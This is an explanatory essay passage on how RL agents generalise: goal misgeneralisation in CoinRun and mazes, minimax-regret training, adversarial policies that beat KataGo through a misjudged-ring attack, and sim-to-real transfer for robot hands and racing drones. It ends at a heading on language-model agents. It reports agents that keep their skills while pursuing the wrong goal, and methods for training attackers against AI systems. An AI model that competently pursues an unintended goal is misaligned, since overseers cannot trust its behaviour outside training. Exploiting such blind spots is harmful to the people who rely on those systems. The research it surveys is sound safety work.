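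Ghosh and colleagues call the general version of this problem an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable MDP that is "epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment from those consistent with the agent's training, weighted by how probable each is. The agent sees the state but not which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time if the agent's initial probabilities were right. The agent should therefore look for the best policy for the POMDP, which may differ from the best one for the training levels.

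In one experiment, an agent had up to 20 guesses at the label of each photograph of clothing and lost a point for every wrong guess. After training on 10,000 pictures, when it mislabeled a new picture, it would repeat that label at every later guess. Two other agents were modified to respond differently to a first mistake. One then guessed at random, and the other worked through the remaining labels in order of likelihood. Both did as well as the first agent on the training pictures and better on new ones.

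The best action at test time may even be one that was never best in training. In another of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. It can learn to read every map perfectly in the training zoos, so training favours the map. In new zoos, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps.

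This account helps explain why random actions were so useful in CoinRun, since an agent that sometimes acts at random is less likely to repeat a mistake forever. But randomness only helps where the agent is uncertain. Suppose a maze has ten forks in a row, and the exit is at the end of either ten left turns or ten right turns. An agent that picks a direction at random at the first fork and keeps turning that way finds the exit on half of its attempts, while one that picks at random at every fork finds it on one attempt in 1,024.

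The exact epistemic POMDP is usually too hard to compute, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy, and uses the combined policy in the test. Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games known for large gaps between training and test scores, using 200 training levels. LEEP scored higher on unseen levels in three games and about the same in the fourth, and its gap was smaller in all four. On the maze game, a set of policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so part of LEEP's gain there came from using several policies.

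In a maze experiment with only 50 training levels, a PPO agent's score on unseen mazes fell during training until it was lower than that of the untrained policy, which moved at random. Random movement eventually reaches the goal, a piece of cheese, in some mazes, while an agent that keeps following a wrong route may never reach it.

The theory covers new levels of a known kind of game. It still needs a set of possible environments with a probability for each, so it doesn't deal with Knightian uncertainty.

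### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

In the CoinRun tests, the coin lay at the far right of the unseen levels too, so an agent could get a perfect score by learning either to fetch the coin or to run to the right. To tell these apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

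Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but scores badly because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. In the previous experiments, the agents that failed on new levels had mostly failed in this second way. The distinction matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent causes.

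An agent can collect many coins without seeking them, because it runs into them on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a coin that the agent couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one, so they may not have ignored the coin completely.

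Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and a larger share helped more. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent seek it wherever it was. The amount of variation needed differs between games. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was in the test. They still did so after training with the cheese in various places near the corner, unless those places covered quite a large region.

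The agent was correctly rewarded only for getting the coin, but running to the right earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. Which goal the agent learned therefore depended on which was easier for the network to learn. The number of levels made no difference, because even 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place contain no information about what to do when it is somewhere else.

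Some of these cases may not be mistakes. In another maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might have made the same choice.

In a game with keys and chests, an agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

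"Goal" here describes behaviour, and the network may have no single goal inside it. PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall that ends each level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic valued the far side less. The actor behaved as if the goal was to move right, while the critic's values fit a goal of reaching the wall.

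Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish the two types of failure by calculation. They compared how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. In a simple grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. But they constructed these paths for the test, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

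### Choosing training levels automatically

Moving the coin in 2% of levels is an easy fix once somebody suspects that its position matters. It is harder to find levels that expose an agent's mistake without knowing in advance what the mistake is.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) automatically adjusted the difficulty of training levels to the agent's performance, which could produce better results from less training. They also found that the agent's success on levels designed by people depended heavily on the level generator used in training.

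Later methods choose levels by regret, the return the agent loses compared with the best policy for the level. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. A maze with the cheese walled off has zero regret because even the best policy fails there, so the adversary would not favor it. An adversary that searched for low scores could choose that maze, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

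Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extends this to two-player games. His method, MAESTRO, chooses levels and opponents in pairs, because a level may be difficult only against a particular opponent. As training went on, it chose laser-tag arenas with more walls and racing tracks with more sharp turns.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to wrong goals. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99 out of a possible 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it can end with this policy. But if the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of the mazes where the mouse is later used, the same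 policy may lose an average of 0.9 per maze.

The goal of training under *minimax regret* is instead the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the mazes to maximize it. If the mouse always ran to the corner, the adversary would always put the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret would rise from 0.01 to as much as 1, so its policy would no longer be nearly optimal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this argument in general. If the share of revealing levels in training is no larger than the margin of error that training allows, a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still count as nearly optimal. But any policy within that margin of the minimax-regret optimum is also within that margin of optimal for every mix of the available levels. The second result assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, and a slightly weaker version holds when it can't.

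The first result shows that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it does. That also depends on what networks learn most easily. The 2% experiment in CoinRun shows that ordinary training sometimes needs very few levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation over a fixed mix of levels with several methods that select levels by regret. In generated grid mazes, domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation when levels that would reveal a wrong goal were rare. The regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones did best, but even these didn't always find a policy with the right goal. The guarantee for regret-based training assumes an adversary that finds the worst levels, or comes close, which practical methods may not do.

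The approach also needs a correct reward in the rare levels that the adversary finds, which are the ones a designer is least likely to have checked. The adversary can also only choose from levels that the generator can build. The original CoinRun generator always put the coin at the far right, so no selection of its levels could have revealed that an agent was ignoring the coin.

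## A superhuman Go program beaten by unfamiliar play

When a program learns by playing against itself, the way it plays limits its training data, much as the level generator did in CoinRun. The best evidence comes from Go, where programs that beat the strongest professionals have lost to a strategy that amateurs can easily defeat.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it. A group is "alive" if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces that the opponent can't fill at the same time.

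KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. David Wu released it in 2019 while working at the trading firm Jane Street, and volunteers now donate the computing power for its training.

### How self-play makes training data

Given a board position, KataGo's neural network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A search then looks ahead by trying sequences of moves and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Each position the search adds counts as one *visit*, so more visits per move mean more search.

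KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its network is then adjusted so that its move probabilities better match the moves the search rated best, and its estimates of the chance of winning better match the actual results. The improved network plays the next games, so its opponent gets stronger at the same rate as it does, and nobody has to supply any examples.

The drawback is that KataGo trains on positions that it and its recent versions tend to reach, a tiny part of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. Suppose the network wrongly rates some shape as alive. Both players use the same network, so neither tries to capture the shape, and its survival seems to confirm the rating. Random moves rarely expose the error if the capture takes a long series of purposeful moves.

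Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training on a game as large as Go has no such guarantee.

Go is a useful test because its rules never change, so the experiments vary only the opponent. The rules also define every possible position and move in advance, so there is no Knightian uncertainty. By contrast, in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026), Kejriwal, Thomas and Li alter the rules of poker and the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma while the players' strategies stay fixed.

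### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's network fixed while the attacker played against it, and trained the attacker only on its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

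The attacker started as a random network, which would have lost every game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won because a game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

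They repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, eventually letting it search as well, and got a second attacker with a different strategy. It also beat the original KataGo, without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so either could easily be off by ten percentage points. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

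The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program's record against strong players doesn't show how it will do against every weaker one.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

The attacker first places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. It then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, which usually wins the game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

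Wu's explanation, reported in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups with branches but fails for groups that form a loop. For example, a network might count by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a row of stones the total stops at the end, but in a ring it can go round again, so the network might count eight liberties as 16.

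This is still a hypothesis, but some evidence supports it. A post in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* compares similar positions and reports that KataGo goes wrong only when the surrounding stones form a closed ring. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without, and found a clear difference in a few parts of one layer of the network.

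Such rings rarely occur in normal games. According to the same thread, a competent human player wouldn't let an opponent build one, and random play doesn't produce them because they take deliberate effort.

The attack also works against other Go programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs often play different moves.

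Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked version of KataGo on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat virtually anyone. *Human games*, a collection of his results, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

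Pelrine kept winning partly because the bot's policy was frozen. A human champion who lost to the same plan several times would start watching for it, but the bot's network did not change between the first game and the fifteenth.

### Why more search only partly helps

If the capture is a few moves away, a search will reach it and correct the network's mistake. But the attack has often succeeded long before the capture. In one of Pelrine's games, KataGo's ring was lost nearly 40 moves before he captured it. A search that stops before the capture evaluates positions where the ring is still standing, using the same network that overrates rings, so averaging thousands of these estimates doesn't remove the error.

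The number of visits needed also grows very quickly with depth. If only two moves were worth considering at each turn, 4,096 visits would cover every sequence of 11 moves, and 10 million would cover every sequence of 22. KataGo's search goes deeper along the most promising lines, but the network's outputs determine which lines those are. According to Wang and colleagues, 10 million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

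### Three attempted defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against KataGo at only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring.

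In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. Their modest aim was a program that doesn't make losing mistakes a person would avoid, and that an attacker trained with little compute can't reliably beat.

The first defence was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then made up a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training the defender against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

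The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to detect that a large group closes into a loop. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two parts of the board directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

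| Defence | Result against known attackers | Win rate of newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Never loses to the original attacker | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023 network); 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 network) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loses only a few percent of games to attackers from earlier rounds | 42% at 65,536 visits for one; 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096 for another |
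| Vision transformer | Loses 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All three defences failed against new attackers, though the second made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, but it never learned to beat a defender that searched much more. The attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits needed 26%.

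All the new attackers in the table still used rings, but they varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these variants about equally easy to handle, so the defenders seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea. Too little practice can't be the whole explanation, because the second defence used far more games against attackers than KataGo's official training did.

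Retraining can also overcorrect. In the forum thread's test results, KataGo's estimates for some safe rings fell sharply partway through the new training, as if the network had learned that rings usually die.

The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots, but they didn't test a program trained in another way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep updating while attackers look for an exploit. They also want ways to find attacks with less computing power, because training the attackers in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as training the defender.

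One attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced KataGo to give up two stones that it didn't need to lose. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but here the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevented this. According to a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, similar shapes occur in real games but are usually harmless because the superko rule doesn't come into play. The mistake unfolds in two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring.

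### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The developers have continued to correct blind spots as people find them. KataGo's download page, *Extra Networks*, describes the training for this as continuing through 2025. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), include an experimental memory that was added in October 2025 and was off by default when it came out. If a user explores a line of play and the search finds a good move it had missed, KataGo can use that discovery when the user goes back to an earlier position, without changing the network's weights.

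KataGo has since adopted transformers too. According to *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, the new networks misread complicated fights less often. AI Sensei sells Go analysis, so it has an interest in saying this, and the notice doesn't mention rings. The earlier vision transformer shows that switching to a transformer is no defence by itself, though KataGo's new networks may have learned from many more ring positions. There seems to be no published test of newly trained attackers against the networks of 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear whether the weakness is gone.

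### How much a worst case says about ordinary play

Wang and colleagues' attacker played a huge number of games to find a weakness in one program. An obvious objection is that a thorough enough search will find a failure in almost any complex system, and that finding one is little evidence of how often the system fails in normal use.

The objection depends on the difference between an ordinary distribution shift and a worst case. In an ordinary shift, new situations arise without regard to the agent's weaknesses, like the unseen levels used to measure the generalisation gap, and the agent's average performance is what matters. In the worst case, somebody chooses the situation because the agent does badly in it. Suppose a vulnerable ring came up in one normal game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every such game. Its average win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent who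 could create a ring in every game would nearly always win.

KataGo's history supports the objection for ordinary play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. The win rates in the tables therefore don't show how KataGo performs against people who are simply trying to play well.

But once opponents know about a rare weakness, they can quickly make it a common cause of losses. Pelrine learned the strategy from the attacker's game records alone, and other players soon used it against several Go programs. A program with a frozen policy can't adapt until its developers release an update.

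KataGo also makes mistakes when no opponent is trying to cause them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an early account of KataGo's training, describes blind spots for unusual shapes as a known weakness of superhuman Go programs, even in ordinary games. In February 2026 KataGo's developers expanded their library of openings for the small 9 by 9 board, and the deeper analysis changed some lines from a draw to a win or loss, or the reverse. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most openings previously judged to be draws were still judged draws, and that many of the revised estimates were for moves KataGo already rated as inferior and would seldom play.

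## Robots trained in simulation and used in the physical world

KataGo trained on the same game it would later play, because a program can implement the rules of Go exactly. A physics simulator can only approximate a real robot, but engineers often train a robot's policy in one, then run it on the real machine and hope that the differences don't matter.

Engineers train robots in simulation because practice on hardware is slow and expensive, and a robot learning by trial and error can damage itself and whatever is near it. Simulated practice is fast, and simulated crashes damage nothing. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, gave a racing drone 100 million steps of simulated practice in 50 minutes on a single workstation. Engineers can also repeat a simulated test exactly, which nobody can do with a real flight.

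### Where simulators differ from machines

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, and the *performance gap*, which is the difference between how well one policy does in each. Engineers can't eliminate the reality gap, but the performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the differences between the two environments.

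Many of the differences between simulation and reality come from contact and friction. Real materials deform under pressure, and a fingertip on a surface may stick, slip and stick again. Simulators replace this with simpler rules to save computing time, so a hand that holds an object securely in simulation may drop it in reality. Engineers may also get an object's mass slightly wrong. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. Few include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors weaker than in simulation. Parts also wear, so a simulator that once matched the robot may not match it months later.

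Sensing differs between simulation and the physical world too. Rendered images don't look quite like camera images, real sensors are noisy, and the light changes. There is also a delay between sensing and acting. If the delay is 40 milliseconds, a drone flying at 100 km/h travels 1.1 metres before it acts on what it sensed.

Training can make a simulator's errors matter more, because it rewards whatever works in the simulator. If simulated feet never slip, a way of walking that depends on perfect grip may get the highest score.

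### How a small error grows

Suppose a drone has to fly along a straight line, and the simulator leaves out a slight sideways pull that moves the real drone 2 cm sideways at every step. If the policy halves any existing deviation at each step, the drone is 2 cm off the line after one step, 3 cm after two and 3.5 cm after three. It never gets further than 4 cm from the line, even though the simulator's error is never corrected.

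But the simulator had no pull, so the drone rarely left the line. Suppose it practised only with deviations of up to 3 cm, and that beyond this its corrections happen to increase the deviation by a tenth at each step. The real drone, which is still being pulled, reaches 3.5 cm on the third step, as before, but ten steps later it is 41 cm off. Each mistake takes it to a state less like those in training, so its next action is less reliable.

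### Domain randomisation step by step

One remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator during training. Engineers first set a range for each parameter they want to vary. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) ended up with simulated cubes between 49 and 66 mm wide, with a mass between 36 and 158 grams. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² in the simulator, although it was always about 9.8 in their laboratory.

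At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new value for every parameter. The policy doesn't receive these values and has to act on its ordinary observations. The learning algorithm updates the same policy after each episode, so over many episodes training favours a policy that does well on average across the draws.

That policy may be a compromise. If it has no estimate of how slippery an object is, the robot's hand has to grip every object hard enough to hold the slipperiest one. A policy with memory can do better, because it can start with a light grip and tighten it if the object slips.

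Akkaya and colleagues measured the benefit most directly on the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. They trained it by supervised learning on rendered images, with and without random changes to lighting, colours and camera angles. The table shows its average error in estimating which way the cube was turned.

| Training images | Error on simulated images | Error on real images |
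|---|---|---|
| Without randomisation | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| With randomisation | 6.52° | 7.81° |

The network trained without randomisation did better in simulation and was useless on real images.

How much randomisation helps depends on how the real world differs from the simulator. A real cube 60 mm wide is much like cubes the policy was trained on, because the range of simulated widths extends to 66 mm. A cube 80 mm wide is outside that range. The policy may still cope, since the task doesn't change abruptly at 66 mm, but it has to extrapolate, and the further it extrapolates, the harder it is to predict the result from its training. A cube with a missing piece is a harder case. Widening the ranges would not help, because no combination of width, mass and gravity produces a missing piece.

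The simulator's parameters can also leave out changes over time. If the simulator draws their values once per episode, the policy is never trained on a change partway through an episode, even if the values before and after are both inside the ranges.

### The hand that solved a Rubik's cube

In an earlier OpenAI project, a robot hand learned to turn a block to a requested position, and engineers spent months adjusting the ranges manually. Akkaya and colleagues, also at OpenAI, automated the adjustment for the Rubik's cube.

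Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. It repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and tests the policy. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them, then moves the edge outwards if the average is above an upper threshold or back if it is below a lower one. The ranges therefore widen only as the policy learns to handle them. In a comparison on the block task, policies trained with wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly.

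The best policy trained for several months and accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. It had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube, either turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. It didn't work out how to solve the puzzle, which ordinary software can do easily.

In the test, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it in a fixed sequence, which is as difficult as solving it but easier to set up. The full sequence took 43 successful moves, including 26 quarter turns of a face, and Akkaya and colleagues counted 22 moves as half. Cameras tracked the cube's position in every trial, but in most trials sensors inside the cube measured how its faces were turned. Each row of the table covers ten trials.

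| Ranges | How the faces were tracked | Average successful moves | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Widened automatically | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Widened automatically | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Part of the improvement came from longer training. After the same two weeks of training, the policy with automatically widened ranges averaged only 3.8 moves, compared with 1.8 for the policy whose ranges were set by hand. The full scramble was also about as hard as a Rubik's cube gets, since almost every position needs fewer than 26 quarter turns. The percentages are rough because each is based on ten trials, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

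Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the robot hand in ways it had not trained for. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube and hand with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still turn and flip the cube several times under each of these conditions. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), that the system "can handle situations it never saw during training". But the researchers didn't measure success rates in these tests, so we don't know how much worse the hand performed. The training had also included disturbances generated by random neural networks, to stand in for physical effects that the simulator left out, so the pokes may have been less unfamiliar to the policy than they seem.

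The researchers measured adaptation in simulation. The policy had a memory, an internal state that changed as it handled the cube while the network's weights stayed fixed. Over 10,000 trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a trial, the next flip was slower again. They also trained a small separate network on the memory, and it soon classified the cube as larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy. The policy was evidently inferring which of its training environments it was in, as the meta-learning agents described earlier do.

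In another of these tests, the researchers locked a random joint after the tenth flip. The failure rate jumped and then fell as the policy adjusted, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been locked from the start. Results in those trials never matched those with an undamaged hand. The frozen policy used its memory to recover partially from the damage, at least in the simulator.

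The project also accidentally tested how a frozen policy performs on changed hardware. Akkaya and colleagues reran the policy from the earlier block project on their current robot, after modifying its fingertips, tendons and cage. The policy had originally averaged 18.8 successful turns of the block in a row, but now it averaged 4.0. The team presumes that the modifications, which were meant as improvements, caused the drop.

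### Swift and the human champions

Kaufmann and colleagues dealt with the reality gap for Swift, their racing drone, by measuring where the simulator was wrong and correcting it, instead of randomising the drone's dynamics.

After training a first policy in simulation, the researchers flew the real drone around the race track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They compared the recording with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates of its position. They then added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further. This narrowed the gap between simulation and reality, but only for that drone on that track.

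The races took place in June 2022 in an airport hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, all international or national champions. It also set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Swift took no account of its opponent and always flew as fast as it could, whereas a person might slow down to protect a lead.

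Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift can fail when the track looks different from how it did in training, for example because the lighting has changed. Human pilots cope with such changes. They can also crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies, whereas Swift was never trained to recover from a crash.

Simulated tests confirmed how much Swift relied on data from real flights. Kaufmann and colleagues tested other controllers with more realistic aerodynamics or noisier position estimates than those controllers were designed for. None completed a lap, including one trained with domain randomisation, while Swift's method succeeded every time. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift's method had used the real flight data. The other controllers improved when given the same data on sensing errors, but Swift's was still the only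 one to complete the track reliably.

Swift therefore had the same two advantages that Gazi and colleagues see behind GT Sophy's success, an accurate simulator and a stable task.

### Racing drones and walking robots since 2025

Later drones have needed less preparation on site. *On Your Own* (2025) describes one that flies at the level of professional pilots in arenas with no motion-capture system to provide data for fine-tuning. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that had only one camera and its motion sensors. In April 2025 it won a competition in Abu Dhabi whose organisers supplied the drone and banned all external tracking. It beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, flying at up to 100 km/h.

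MonoRace relied on heavy domain randomisation. Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies, in most cases varying the simulated drone's properties by 40% or 50% in either direction. In simulated tests with variations of 30%, about 90% of flights succeeded. Their most reliable policy completed 88.4% of its 43 real flights, and most of its failures involved hardware or work still in progress.

During the fastest real lap, the forces on the drone and the speeds of its motors sometimes went outside the 30% test band, and the drone kept flying steadily. Bahnam and colleagues present this as evidence that the policy works beyond the conditions it was designed for. But that policy was trained with variations of 45% or more in most parameters, so a measurement outside the test band may still have been within the training range. The lap is therefore good evidence that training on wide ranges helps,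 but weaker evidence about how the policy performs outside those ranges.

The simulator predicted lap times well but was poor at predicting crashes. Some real crashes happened because the drone misjudged its position from the camera images, and the simulator did not accurately reproduce those errors. The same drone came third in a race between four drones because nobody had given it a way to avoid collisions. Varying the motors and aerodynamics more widely in simulation would not have solved either problem.

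People still had to correct for damage to the drone. Its camera sat on a flexible mount, and the angle often shifted after an impact or repair. The team then flew a lap with one of the safer policies, compared where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have been, and corrected the camera angle in the software. The drone flew well again after this correction, although its policy had not learned from the crash.

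Aljalbout and colleagues credit large-scale parallel simulation for four-legged robots that move robustly over difficult terrain and, more recently, for progress on two-legged ones. They also warn that real ground has debris and patches of varying friction, which simulators leave out or reduce to simple random noise. Real disturbances come in clusters, but a robot that has practised with a separate random slip at each step may never have taken five steps in a row on wet leaves.

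### The Rusting Pendulum

All of these robots used frozen policies, although the hand's memory changed. Behdin and colleagues built a small simulation to show how gradual wear affects a frozen policy.

Their Rusting Pendulum is a rod with a hinge at one end. The agent applies a twisting force at the hinge to swing the rod upright and keep it there, and its reward is higher the more upright and still the rod is. It observes the rod's position and speed. Friction in the hinge slows the rod by an amount proportional to its speed:

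change in speed per step = (effect of gravity + effect of the applied force − b × speed) × length of the step

The coefficient b, which the agent never observes, grows during the experiment, slowly at first and then faster. With steps of 0.05 seconds, friction would remove 5% of the rod's speed per step when b is 1 and 10% when b is 2.

One agent learned throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps, with no resets. It used Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with the same constant step size of 0.1 as the fast learner in the van example. Every 30,000 steps, Behdin and colleagues saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. They did the same with a pendulum that didn't rust.

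On the ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as friction increased, because they had never learned to apply the stronger forces needed to raise a stiff rod. The agent that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared over 30 runs.

The algorithm and the way of freezing it were the same for the ordinary pendulum and the rusty one, so the rust must have caused the decline. A real robot would have changed in several ways at once, making the causes harder to separate.

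The experiment can't show how soon a real robot's frozen policy would fail, because Behdin and colleagues chose how fast the hinge rusted. They also note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. The learner received an accurate reward at every step, which a robot outside a laboratory may not, and the only consequence of a bad action was a low score. Its value estimates came from a simple linear formula, whereas large neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn.

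The frozen copies were also a weak comparison, because each had trained only on the friction up to the moment when Behdin and colleagues saved it. A policy trained from the start across a wide range of friction, with a memory like the robot hand's to work out how stiff the hinge had become, might have kept raising the rod without further learning, at least until rust pushed the friction beyond the range its designers had chosen.

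## Language-model agents trained in many artificial environments

When engineers vary friction and gravity in a simulator, they hope that a policy that works in many training environments will also work in a new one. Companies train language models with the same hope on a much larger scale, using software projects, command lines and imitation office programs as the environments.

A language model is first trained to predict text. It becomes an agent when a program called a *harness* connects it to a computer, passes on its commands and returns the results. The harness also determines which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work remains in its input. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, each command is an action, and the computer is the environment.

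### A task, a checker and eight attempts

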